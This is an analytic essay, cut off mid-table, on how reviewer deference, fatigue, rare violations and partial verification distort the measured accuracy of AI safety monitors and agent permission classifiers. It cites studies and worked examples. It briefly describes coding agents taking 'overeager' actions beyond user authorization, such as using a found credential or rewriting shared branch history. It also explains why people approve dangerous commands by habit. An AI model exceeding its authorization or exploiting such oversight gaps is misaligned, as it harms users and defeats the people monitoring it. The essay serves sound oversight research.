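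The best-known evidence of decision fatigue is a study of judges, who were much more likely to grant parole in the morning or after a food break. Critics have argued that the study overestimated the effect. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 studies, most of them in healthcare. One of the 23 analyzed 605,835 earnings forecasts and found that financial analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day.

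Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* that most of this literature is weak. Researchers usually looked for patterns in existing records without deciding in advance what would count as fatigue, and schedules often put different cases at different times of day. Andersson and colleagues fixed their hypotheses and analysis before they received the data, which covered 231,076 calls to 174 nurses on a Swedish medical advice line. On each call, the nurse rates how urgently the patient needs to be seen.

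Calls go more or less at random to whichever nurse is free. When the morning and afternoon shifts overlapped, nurses who had worked an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls were answering the same stream of patients as nurses who had just started. If decision fatigue were real, the tired nurses should have chosen their own most common rating more often and rated patients as more urgent. The differences were tiny. The odds of choosing the usual rating were 1.07 times as high for the tired nurses, which chance could easily explain. A comparison of calls before and after breaks found small differences in the opposite direction. In all four main tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

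The same records could easily have been read as evidence of fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8 percent of calls around 8 in the morning and 21.1 percent around midnight, but the researchers think the difference more likely reflects a different mix of calls. A team that plots its reviewers' decisions by hour could likewise mistake a change in its agents' overnight work for reviewer fatigue.

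The study is strong evidence against a general decline in judgment over a working day. But it measured shifts in ratings without correct answers to compare them with, so it could not show whether tired nurses missed more emergencies. The work was also varied. Nurses took about 21 calls in a typical shift, each with a person on the line, and gave the highest rating to 16 percent of them. A reviewer who approves hundreds of similar commands faces much longer runs of the same answer and far rarer targets.

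### When violations are rare

Rarity can make people miss targets even when they are not tired. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search images for target objects in a task modeled on baggage screening, and varied how often a target was present.

| Share of images with a target | Targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined results from 29 publications and found that rarity made people much less willing to report a target but had no reliable effect on d′, a measure of how well they tell targets from non-targets. Radiologists and airport screeners shifted about as much as novices did, so experience didn't clearly protect them. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts,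 so the average effect may be overstated.

A stricter criterion is a sensible response to rarity, up to a point. Suppose a fraction *p* of cases are violations. To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, a reviewer should call a case a violation only when

P(evidence | violation) / P(evidence | harmless) > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

If half of all cases are violations and both errors are equally bad, the right-hand side is 1, and the reviewer should choose whichever explanation fits the evidence better. If only 1 percent are violations, the right-hand side is 99. The table below shows the effect on an ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2.5, assuming, as is usual, that the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width.

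| Share of violations | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Evidence ratio required | Violations missed | Harmless cases marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 72% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50 | 1.98 | 16% | 6.4% |

So a reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible can be expected to miss nearly three-quarters of rare violations. If the same reviewer treats a miss as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio Turan uses for the most dangerous actions, they can be expected to miss only 16 percent. Telling reviewers to be accurate, or scoring them on overall accuracy, therefore encourages them to miss violations.

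Rarity also affects how long people look. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading model with two thresholds, one for how much evidence a person needs to identify a target and another for how long they search before giving up. A reviewer who expects to find nothing may stop reading before they reach the encoded command. Attention probably plays a part too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that were present either 10 or 50 percent of the time. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of the rare targets to drifting attention. If they are right, rarity and boredom are hard to separate even in the laboratory.

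The size of the shift in criterion also depends on feedback. In about a third of the results that Caruso and colleagues combined, researchers told people after each image whether they were right, and the shift was considerably larger there than in searches without feedback. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was no target, so people learn to expect none. Reviewers who label transcripts seldom find out whether they were right, so experiments with this kind of feedback may overstate how often these reviewers miss targets.

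Without feedback, the error can also go the other way. In some classification tasks, people whose targets became rarer began to count milder examples as targets, an effect called prevalence-induced concept change. The effect has been harder to find in visual search than in classification, but deciding whether an agent "circumvented a control" is a classification task with a vague boundary. If real circumvention became rare, reviewers might start applying the label to harmless workarounds.

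The rate of violations reviewers see depends on where a team gets its labels. In the earlier example of live traffic, a random blind sample has one violation in 1,000 cases and the flagged queue has about one in 63. The calibration set has one in ten. Reviewers of the random sample can't defer to an AI verdict because they don't see one, but they have the least reason to expect a violation.

One type of violation can be very rare even if violations overall are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Adding more ordinary violations to a review queue might therefore do little to help reviewers catch a type they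 have almost never seen.

### Approving by habit

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use "approval fatigue" to describe how people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. They point out that these people are usually trying to do their own work at the same time. On the opportunity-cost view, this is a bad arrangement because they always have a more rewarding task to return to.

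The largest published test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In manual mode, this coding agent asks the user before it runs commands, and in auto mode a classifier checks each action instead. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked it 13.6 percent of the time, and the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

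| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A team that used the testers' approvals as labels would count those 800 correct blocks as false alarms. The middle column is nearly as bad for calibration. A team would need labels to find the commands that the classifier missed, but testers caught only 6 of those 116 (5 percent), compared with 15 percent of the commands that the classifier caught.

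Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early in the session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

That is a large relative drop, but it explains few of the misses. If testers had blocked 17 percent throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and would still have approved 874. They were approving most of the commands from the start. Some may have brought the habit from their everyday work. Others may not have recognized the danger, or may have thought that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. People working in their own codebases have more to lose and know which files matter, so they might catch more, but they might also trust a familiar agent more and catch less.

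The decline itself is uncertain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show the same person getting worse. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved quickly from the start, or their tasks may have involved more routine commands. Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers in each group, but if the block rate fell from 17 to 5 percent and averaged 13.6, the late group had at most about 300 testers, who blocked at most about 15 commands.

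Even a real decline could have any of the four causes, because by the fiftieth prompt testers had spent longer at work, judged more requests, approved nearly all of them and seen little or nothing dangerous. Habit may affect the physical response as well as the judgment, since people who have given the same response many times can give it again before they have finished thinking. To tell the causes apart, researchers would have to vary the number of prompts independently of the time worked, and include requests that deserve a refusal for some harmless reason.

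Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users reject only 3 percent of permission prompts but 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval. Users evidently do push back on plans, which are less frequent, easier to read and closer to what they care about.

But the two rates don't measure the same kind of decision. Someone may reject a plan because they prefer another design, not because it seems dangerous. And if 97 percent of permission requests are safe, a careful user should approve 97 percent of them. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The 3 percent figure is consistent with habitual approval, but the planted commands are much better evidence of it.

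Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Approval logs therefore leave out many of the actions that users had grown tired of approving.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers' low block rate is still hard to dismiss, because the commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous. But Anthropic gives the 89 percent figure without a count of the safe commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions.

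### When sending more cases to people backfires

If reviewers become less reliable as cases pile up, every unnecessary case makes them worse at judging the important ones. Turan builds a simulation around this idea. The guard sends actions above its threshold to a person, and the person's reliability *r* depends on the load ℓ, the number of cases they have already received:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

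*C* is the reviewer's capacity. Reviewers catch every dangerous action until their load exceeds *C*. Each case beyond that lowers their reliability by the slope, which Turan sets at 0.02, down to a floor of 0.2. With a capacity of 25, a reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions at a load of 50, and one in five at loads of 65 or more.

Danger can get through because the guard allowed an action on its own or because a tired reviewer approved it. Sending more cases to the reviewer reduces the first kind of error and increases the second. For a capacity of 25, Turan's simulation gives this result on the set of 125 actions:

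| Share of actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through |
|---|---|
| 64% (the best setting) | 42% |
| 100% | 57% |

Suppose a reviewer is just past capacity and the guard sends one more action, with a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Even a perfect check of that action would catch only 0.1 dangerous actions on average. But reviewing it also lowers the reviewer's reliability on each later case by 2 percentage points, until reliability reaches its floor. If ten dangerous actions follow before then, the reviewer catches 0.2 fewer of them on average, twice what the extra check gained.

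This is a simulation, and Turan says the result follows from assuming that reviewers tire in this way. No one fitted the capacity, slope or floor to real people. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers missed about 83 percent of dangerous commands early in their sessions. The formula counts cases but ignores breaks, how long each case takes and how rare dangerous cases are. Turan proposes a study of real reviewers to measure the fatigue curve.

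Whether the warning applies depends on the shape of that curve. If reliability stays level, as the English radiologists' ability to find cancers did over 200 cases, sending more cases to people takes more of their time but never lets more danger through.

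## How label errors change a monitor's measured accuracy

Deference and fatigue both put wrong labels into a calibration set. Reviewers who copy the monitor's mistakes make it look more accurate than it is, while tired reviewers who make their own mistakes usually make it look less accurate. If both happen at once, the distortions can partly cancel, so the measured accuracy may be close to correct even though many labels are wrong.

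A simple model gives a sense of the sizes involved. It uses the deference rate *d* and assumes that reviewers rely on their own judgment whenever they don't defer. Then, for any case,

P(reviewer labels it a violation) = d·v + (1 − d)·r

The verdict *v* is 1 if the monitor flagged the case and 0 if it cleared it. The term *r* is the reviewer's own chance of labeling a case a violation. It equals their sensitivity for real violations and their false-alarm rate, or one minus their specificity, for harmless cases. Deference raises *d*, while fatigue lowers *r* for real violations.

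A reviewer working alone might label 90 percent of real violations and 2 percent of harmless cases as violations. Suppose this reviewer instead defers to the monitor half the time. If the monitor clears a real violation, the chance that the reviewer labels it correctly falls from 90 percent to 45 percent. If the monitor flags a harmless case, the chance that the reviewer labels it a violation rises from 2 percent to 51 percent.

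### One monitor, several sets of labels

Suppose the reviewer labels 10,000 transcripts, 500 of which contain a violation. The monitor, which is weaker than the one in the earlier 1,000-case example, catches 70 percent of the violations and clears 95 percent of the harmless transcripts. It raises 350 correct flags and 475 false alarms, so its precision is 350/825, or 42 percent.

If the reviewer never defers, the number of cases that the monitor flags and the reviewer also labels a violation is

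500 × 0.70 × 0.90 + 9,500 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 315 + 9.5 = 324.5

The calculation assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the monitor's. For example, it assumes the reviewer is no more likely to miss a real violation that the monitor missed than one it caught. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* (Menten and Lesaffre, 2015) gives the formula for any number of imperfect tests. The table below shows the results for different rates of deference, and for a tired reviewer who never defers but catches only 60 percent of violations. The counts are rounded expected values.

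| Labels | Flagged, labeled violation | Flagged, labeled harmless | Cleared, labeled violation | Cleared, labeled harmless | Measured sensitivity | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 350 | 475 | 150 | 9,025 | 70% | 42% |
| d = 0 | 325 | 500 | 315 | 8,860 | 51% | 39% |
| d = 0.35 | 500 | 325 | 205 | 8,970 | 71% | 61% |
| d = 0.5 | 575 | 250 | 158 | 9,017 | 78% | 70% |
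| d = 0.9 | 775 | 50 | 32 | 9,143 | 96% | 94% |
| Tired, d = 0 | 220 | 605 | 270 | 8,905 | 45% | 27% |

The same monitor can look poor or excellent depending on how often reviewers defer to its verdicts. At a deference rate of 0.9, a team would think the monitor caught nearly every violation and almost never raised a false alarm, when it actually misses 30 percent of violations and most of its flags are wrong.

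At a deference rate of 0.35, measured sensitivity is almost exactly right, but only because the reviewer's own errors lower it by about as much as the copied errors raise it. Measured precision is still far too high, at 61 percent instead of 42. In this example, sensitivity comes out right when *d* is about 0.33 and precision when *d* is about 0.05, so no single deference rate makes both correct. A team whose labels reproduced the true sensitivity, known from another test, could still be badly wrong about precision.

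Specificity gives little warning, because harmless cases are so common that it stays between 94 and 99 percent in every row.

The number of violations in the labels can also mislead. There are 500 real violations, but the labels contain 640 when *d* is 0 and 807 when it is 0.9. The tired reviewer's count of 490 is the closest, but it includes 190 harmless cases and leaves out 200 real violations.

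### Why independent errors and copied errors differ

With no deference, the reviewer wrongly marks 190 of the 9,500 harmless cases as violations. The monitor correctly clears about 180 of these, and each one counts as a miss. So more than half of the monitor's 315 apparent misses are the reviewer's mistakes.

Precision falls because the reviewer overlooks 35 of the 350 violations that the monitor flagged, so those correct flags are counted as false alarms. The reviewer happens to make the same mistake as the monitor on only about 10 harmless cases, so few false alarms are counted as correct flags.

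The monitor is right in about 94 percent of all cases, so a reviewer's independent error usually falls on a case that the monitor got right, and the correct verdict is counted as an error. A copied error can only fall on a case that the monitor got wrong, and the wrong verdict is counted as correct. Of the monitor's 625 errors in this example, about 25 are counted as correct when *d* is 0, 325 when it is 0.5, and 565 when it is 0.9.

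Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, also found in simulations that independent errors in the reference labels usually lowered measured accuracy, while strongly correlated errors raised it. In one simulation, a classifier no better than a coin toss scored fairly high because the label errors coincided with its own.

The reviewer model gives a similar result. Suppose a monitor flags half of all transcripts at random. If the reviewer defers half the time, its measured sensitivity is 94 percent and its measured precision 53 percent, although the true figures are 50 and 5 percent. On sensitivity, it beats the useful monitor in the table. (Real reviewers would presumably stop trusting a monitor that flagged every other transcript, so *d* would not stay at 0.5 for long.)

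Fatigue doesn't always lower both measures. The tired reviewer in the table has become worse at telling violations from harmless cases, but much of the research on vigilance suggests that people instead become less willing to flag a case. If this reviewer's ability to tell the two apart (d′) stayed the same while their sensitivity fell from 90 to 60 percent, their false-alarm rate would fall from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent. The monitor's measured sensitivity would then be 68 percent, which is closer to the truth than the 51 percent from the fresh reviewer's labels. But its measured precision would be 26 percent, and the labels would contain about 310 violations instead of 500.

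When the reviewer's and monitor's errors are independent, a reviewer who overlooks violations removes the same proportion of the cases the monitor caught as of the cases it missed, so the monitor's measured sensitivity barely changes. Most of the error in measured sensitivity comes from the reviewer's false alarms. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a reference test finds only half of the people with typhoid but never raises a false alarm. If a new test's errors are independent of the reference test's, its measured sensitivity equals its true sensitivity, 80 percent. If the two tests' errors are moderately correlated among people with typhoid, the new test's measured sensitivity rises to 96 percent.

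When violations are rare, even a small false-alarm rate among reviewers can make a monitor's measured accuracy badly wrong. In the earlier example, a monitor with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent screened 100,000 transcripts containing 100 violations. If our fresh reviewer labeled all of them without seeing the monitor's verdicts, they would correctly identify 90 violations and wrongly label about 2,000 harmless transcripts as violations. The monitor's measured sensitivity would then be 8 percent instead of 80 percent.

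Its measured precision would be 3.4 percent, about twice the true 1.6 percent. So independent errors can also overstate a monitor's precision, here because almost all of its flags are false alarms, and the false alarms the reviewer confirms outnumber the real violations they overlook.

### When the verdict affects the label

Medical researchers have studied these problems for decades because they evaluate diagnostic tests in much the same way. They compare the test with a reference standard, the best available method for identifying who has the disease, and the comparison is misleading if the test's result influences the reference.

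In the most direct case, the test's result is part of the reference it is judged against, which produces incorporation bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) gives the example of a study that used X-rays and CT scans to detect blocked or broken shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The reference was the surgeons' decision to operate, which they made after looking at the scans. Similarly, when a reviewer copies a monitor's verdict, the verdict becomes part of the label. The term *d·v* in the model represents this copying.

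A verdict can influence a reviewer's label even when the reviewer doesn't copy it. Pavlou and colleagues describe diagnostic review bias, in which a positive test result leads people to search the reference evidence more carefully for signs of disease. Reviewers do the reverse when they skim cleared transcripts, as described earlier under automation bias. In the model, *r* then depends on the verdict.

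Suppose the reviewer never defers, but a flag prompts them to look harder, so they recognize 95 percent of the violations that the monitor flagged. They skim the cleared transcripts, where they recognize 60 percent of violations and wrongly mark 0.1 percent of harmless cases as violations. The monitor's measured sensitivity is then 78 percent, the same as with a deference rate of 0.5, even though every label reflects the reviewer's own judgment. Its measured precision is 41 percent, close to its true precision.

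Reviewers may also defer more to clearances than to flags. If a reviewer judges every flagged case independently but copies 90 percent of clearances, measured precision stays at 39 percent, while measured sensitivity rises to 91 percent. This pattern seems likely, since reviewers have to act on a flag but not on a clearance. It is also hard to notice, because a team that sees its reviewers reject many of the monitor's flags will probably conclude that they are judging independently.

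The usual remedy for both biases is blinding. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, say that when an expert panel decides who has a disease, the experts must not know the result of the test under study, even if they use all the other information about the patient. The equivalent for a monitor would be a reviewer who sees the full transcript but not the monitor's score, verdict or explanation.

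### Errors that blinding does not remove

Even reviewers who never see the verdict may miss the same violations as the monitor. In Anthropic's tester study, for example, people doing coding work each received one dangerous permission prompt, and a classifier separately judged the same 1,053 commands. Every command was dangerous, so we know the correct answers and can compare the classifier's real performance with what a team would measure if it used the testers' decisions as labels.

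| Classifier's performance | Correct labels | Testers' decisions as labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 937/1,053 = 89.0% | 137/143 = 95.8% |
| Misses | 116 | 6 |
| Precision | 937/937 = 100% | 137/937 = 14.6% |
| False alarms | 0 | 800 |

The testers' decisions make the classifier look better at catching dangerous commands than it is, and dreadful at leaving safe ones alone. (The true precision of 100 percent says nothing about ordinary work, since the test included no safe commands.)

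The testers couldn't raise false alarms, because there were no safe commands to block. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, its measured sensitivity would have stayed at about 89 percent instead of rising, and they would have caught about 16 of the commands it missed. They caught 6, a shortfall that chance would produce in only about one in 500 such studies. Some commands were probably hard for both people and the classifier to recognize as dangerous, and most of the classifier's misses on those commands weren't counted because the testers missed them too.

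*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) distinguishes this problem, in which the label and the AI share errors, from incorporation bias, in which the AI's output enters the label. It reviews 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth in dental images. In 33 of the studies, the answer treated as correct was a person's reading of the same image that the AI received, and in another the source of the answer was unclear. None of the 44 described the AI's output entering the human label. But a single dental X-ray shows only about a quarter of the inflammation that a microscope finds in the tissue, so the person and the AI will often miss the same disease.

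One commercial system had a sensitivity of 92.3 percent when its answers were compared with two people's reading of the same X-rays. In another study, its sensitivity was 47.9 percent when the comparison was with specialists who read 3D scans without knowing the system's answers. The first study covered only 60 teeth and the studies differed in other ways, so the choice of reference may not explain the whole gap.

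Alkhattab and Bokhary say that for this kind of error, the reference has to use information that the AI did not have, and that hiding the AI's output isn't enough. An AI monitor and its reviewer usually read the same transcript. If an agent runs a script whose contents aren't in it, neither can tell what the script did, and the reviewer's blind label will agree with the monitor's clearance. A reviewer who also has the server logs, or the files that the script changed, could find the violation.

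Using a second model to produce the labels can make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests in which models graded other models' answers to questions with known solutions. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. This inflation was often especially large when the judge and the graded model came from the same company. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves. A team that grades a strong monitor against a weaker labeler, human or machine, should expect to count some of the monitor's correct verdicts as errors.

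All of these comparisons measure agreement with whoever supplied the labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) notes that if a team treats imperfect human labels as the truth, an AI judge's estimated error rates describe how well it agrees with the annotator. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, points out that two tests can agree and both be wrong. When a company compares a new test with something less reliable than a proper reference standard, the agency tells it to report "positive percent agreement" instead of sensitivity.

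An AI judge's agreement with humans also depends on which humans a team asks. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one AI judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlations were between 0.43 and 0.61 for the experts, but only between 0.03 and 0.07 for the crowdworkers. Both groups' average ratings were statistically reliable, so a check of annotator consistency would not have flagged either group.

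### Cases that nobody checks

Reviewers often label only what the monitor flagged. Diagnostic researchers call the resulting distortion partial verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes an example from the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA). Doctors recommend a biopsy only if a man's PSA is above a threshold such as 4 nanograms per milliliter, so researchers learn little about how many men below it have cancer.

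If a team checks only the 825 flags in the worked example and treats every cleared case as harmless, the monitor appears to have no misses and its measured sensitivity is 100 percent. A team that also checks some of the cleared cases can still get the wrong answer if it simply pools all its labels. To isolate this effect, suppose all labels are correct and the team checks every flag and a random tenth of the cleared cases.

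| | Labeled violation | Labeled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (all checked) | 350 | 475 |
| Cleared (one in ten checked) | 15 | about 903 |

From these counts, sensitivity appears to be 350/365, or 96 percent, and specificity about 66 percent. The true figures are 70 and 95 percent. Partial verification generally makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

The team can fix the estimate by counting each checked clearance ten times, which gives 150 misses and the correct sensitivity. But the estimate then depends heavily on the 15 violations found in the sample. The sample could easily have contained 9 or 24 violations by chance, which would have given a sensitivity of 80 or 59 percent. Each reviewer mistake also counts ten times. If the reviewer wrongly marked 2 percent of the harmless clearances as violations, those 18 errors would add 180 misses to the estimate.

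The monitor's verdict can also determine what a reviewer checks for. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* examines studies of whether police officers can tell which drugs a person has taken. In one of them, researchers tested for a particular drug only if the officer had predicted it, so they could detect wrong predictions but not drugs the officer had missed. Similarly, a reviewer who checks a transcript flagged for "data theft" only for data theft can discover that the flag was wrong, but not that the agent also disabled a security log.

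These mistakes are easy to make. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54 percent of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows how hard it is to avoid the problem by testing on real violations. Its test set contains 52 "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but exceeded what the user had authorized, for example by using a credential it had found. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or it had been flagged afterwards. Anthropic says the set is small because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and the company then has to capture and label it. The classifier let 17 percent of these actions through.

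The test set leaves out any overeager action that an employee approved without noticing the danger and that nothing flagged later. The testers rarely blocked dangerous commands, so there may be many such actions.

That could make the 17 percent too low, depending on which actions are missing. Suppose (with invented numbers) that agents attempt 500 overeager actions, half of them obvious and half subtle. The classifier catches 90 percent of the obvious ones and 50 percent of the subtle ones, so it misses 30 percent overall. Employees notice 20 percent of the obvious ones and 2 percent of the subtle ones, which gives a test set of 50 obvious actions and 5 subtle ones. On that set, the classifier would miss only 14 percent.

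The bias could also run the other way. Some actions may have been discovered only because they caused damage, after both the employee and any automated check had missed them, and these could be harder than average for a classifier. But Anthropic's description of the misses makes it seem likely that employees and the classifier make some of the same errors. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly decided that the user had consented to it. For example, "Clean up the PR" doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite a shared branch's history. An employee in a hurry might interpret the request just as broadly and approve the action, which would keep it out of the test set.

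The small size of the set also adds sampling uncertainty. The 17 percent miss rate is about 9 out of 52 actions, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic also used the set to tune the classifier's first stage and to compare designs. Pavlou and colleagues warn that choosing a test's threshold after seeing the results can overstate its accuracy, especially in small studies. Choosing a design after seeing the results carries a similar risk.

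### Rechecking only the disagreements

Rechecking only the cases where reviewers and a monitor disagree can raise agreement but never lower it, because a disputed case may become an agreed one while agreed cases stay as they are. Cases that both got wrong are therefore never rechecked.

*DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) reported agreement before and after such a review. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether chatbots' replies reinforced social stereotypes. To check the judge, three of them independently labeled 125 replies using only the written guidelines. Each then went back to the replies where they had disagreed with the judge, read the judge's label and reasoning, and decided whether that label was acceptable.

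| Majority of annotators compared with the judge | Blind labels | After reviewing disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.91 |

Disputed replies fell from about 26 to 4, and agreement among the annotators rose from 0.74 to 0.83. Hida and colleagues use the review to show how many disputes were ambiguous. They validate the judge with the blind labels and do not treat the second set of figures as an independent measure of agreement. That seems right, because "acceptable" is a lower standard than "correct", and people who have just read an argument for one answer are more likely to find it acceptable.

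In the reviewer model, this kind of review has the same effect as deference, because copying a verdict changes a label only when the reviewer would otherwise have disagreed. Reviewers who copy 85 percent of verdicts at the start produce the same counts as reviewers who label everything blind and then give way in 85 percent of disputes. Hida and colleagues' annotators settled about that share of disputes in the judge's favor. In the worked example, giving way at that rate would raise measured sensitivity from 51 to 94 percent and measured precision from 39 to 91 percent.

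A better second reviewer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose an infallible expert settles every case in the worked example where the label and the verdict disagree, but never looks at the cases where they agree.

| Deference in the original labels | Before the expert's review | After the expert's review | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | Sensitivity 51%, precision 39% | Sensitivity 73%, precision 44% | Sensitivity 70%, precision 42% |
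| d = 0.5 | Sensitivity 78%, precision 70% | Sensitivity 90%, precision 72% | Sensitivity 70%, precision 42% |

If the original labels were blind, the expert's review brings both figures close to the truth, but if reviewers deferred half the time, it moves them further away, even though every change the expert makes is correct. This happens because the expert removes the reviewers' independent errors, which had been lowering the monitor's score, but leaves the errors they copied from the monitor.

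The FDA calls this practice discrepant resolution and tells companies not to use the revised results to estimate a test's accuracy. It knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements, even with a proper reference standard. It says companies must also check at least some of the cases where the two results agree. In the worked example with a deference rate of 0.5, reviewers confirm 575 of the monitor's flags, about 242 of which are harmless. An expert who reexamined a random 50 of the confirmed flags would find about 21 mistakes on average.

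## What corrupted labels do to thresholds, corrected estimates and retraining

Teams also use their labels to set the monitor's threshold, estimate how often their agents break the rules, and often train the next version of the monitor. Deference and fatigue affect each use differently.

### Thresholds

In the worked example of 10,000 transcripts, the monitor raises 825 flags, of which 350 are real violations. Suppose the team wants at least 35 percent of flags to be real, so that engineers keep taking them seriously. The monitor meets that target, with a true precision of 42 percent. But tired reviewers, who recognize only 60 percent of violations, label 605 of the flags harmless. Measured precision is therefore 27 percent, so the team raises the threshold to reduce false alarms.

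If the monitor's scores follow two normal curves of equal width, the team has to raise the threshold until true precision reaches 57 percent to get a measured precision of 35 percent from the tired reviewers' labels. The monitor now raises about 497 flags and catches 283 violations instead of 350. The other 67 are among the cleared transcripts, where a team that reviews only flags will never find them. A shorter queue may tire reviewers less and so raise measured precision, but a team that has met its precision target has little reason to lower the threshold again.

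When reviewers defer half the time, the monitor's measured precision is 70 percent, so the team sees no reason to change anything. Even if the team looks for a better threshold, the labels may keep it from finding one. Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and a lower threshold would catch 50 more violations but raise 400 more false alarms.

| Labels | Penalty at current threshold | Penalty at lower threshold | Labels favor |
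|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1,975 | 1,875 | Lower |
| Fresh reviewer, d = 0 | 3,656 | 3,523 | Lower |
| Fresh reviewer, d = 0.5 | 1,828 | 1,986 | Current |
| Tired reviewer, d = 0 | 3,311 | 3,343 | Current |

The fresh reviewer's blind labels contain many errors but still point to the right threshold. The deferring reviewer saw the 450 extra transcripts marked "cleared" and copied half of those verdicts, so the resulting labels point to the wrong threshold. When the team uses such labels to compare thresholds, the one in force when the reviewers saw the verdicts tends to look best.

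Reviewers' errors can also push a threshold down. Suppose a miss is penalized 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. With correct labels, the current threshold has a lower total penalty than flagging every transcript (7,975 against 9,500). With the tired reviewer's labels, flagging everything has the lower penalty (9,510 against 14,130), and the same is true with the fresh reviewer's blind labels. This happens because both reviewers wrongly mark 2 percent of harmless transcripts as violations, and each of those that the monitor cleared counts as a miss, with a penalty of 50. So fatigue loosens the monitor if the team watches precision, but may not if the team minimizes the total penalty.

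Some systems adjust the threshold automatically. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) describes a detector that sends unusual inputs to a person. The person labels every flagged input and a random sample of the cleared ones, which avoids the bias of checking only flagged inputs. The software then picks the most permissive threshold at which the estimated miss rate, plus a margin for sampling error, stays below a limit such as 5 percent. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) presents an earlier version of this idea.

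The guarantee on the miss rate, however, assumes that every human label is correct. The monitor in the worked example misses 30 percent of violations, but the miss rate estimated from labels with a deference rate of 0.9 is only 4 percent. With enough of these labels, a system with a 5 percent limit would accept the current threshold and might even loosen it.

### Correcting the violation rate

A monitor's flag rate is a poor estimate of how often agents break the rules, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. If θ is the true violation rate, then

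flag rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to AI judges and add a confidence interval that reflects uncertainty about both the judge's error rates and the flag rate. They tested it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The correction brought a GPT-4.1-mini judge's estimates of six models' win rates close to the rates from human votes, which the researchers treated as correct. People voted without the judge's verdicts, so deference to the judge could not have affected their votes.

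Suppose the team in the worked example applies the correction to new traffic in which 1 percent of transcripts contain a violation. The monitor flags 0.01 × 0.70 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.65 percent of all transcripts.

| Labels used to measure the monitor | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 70.0% | 95.0% | 1.0% |
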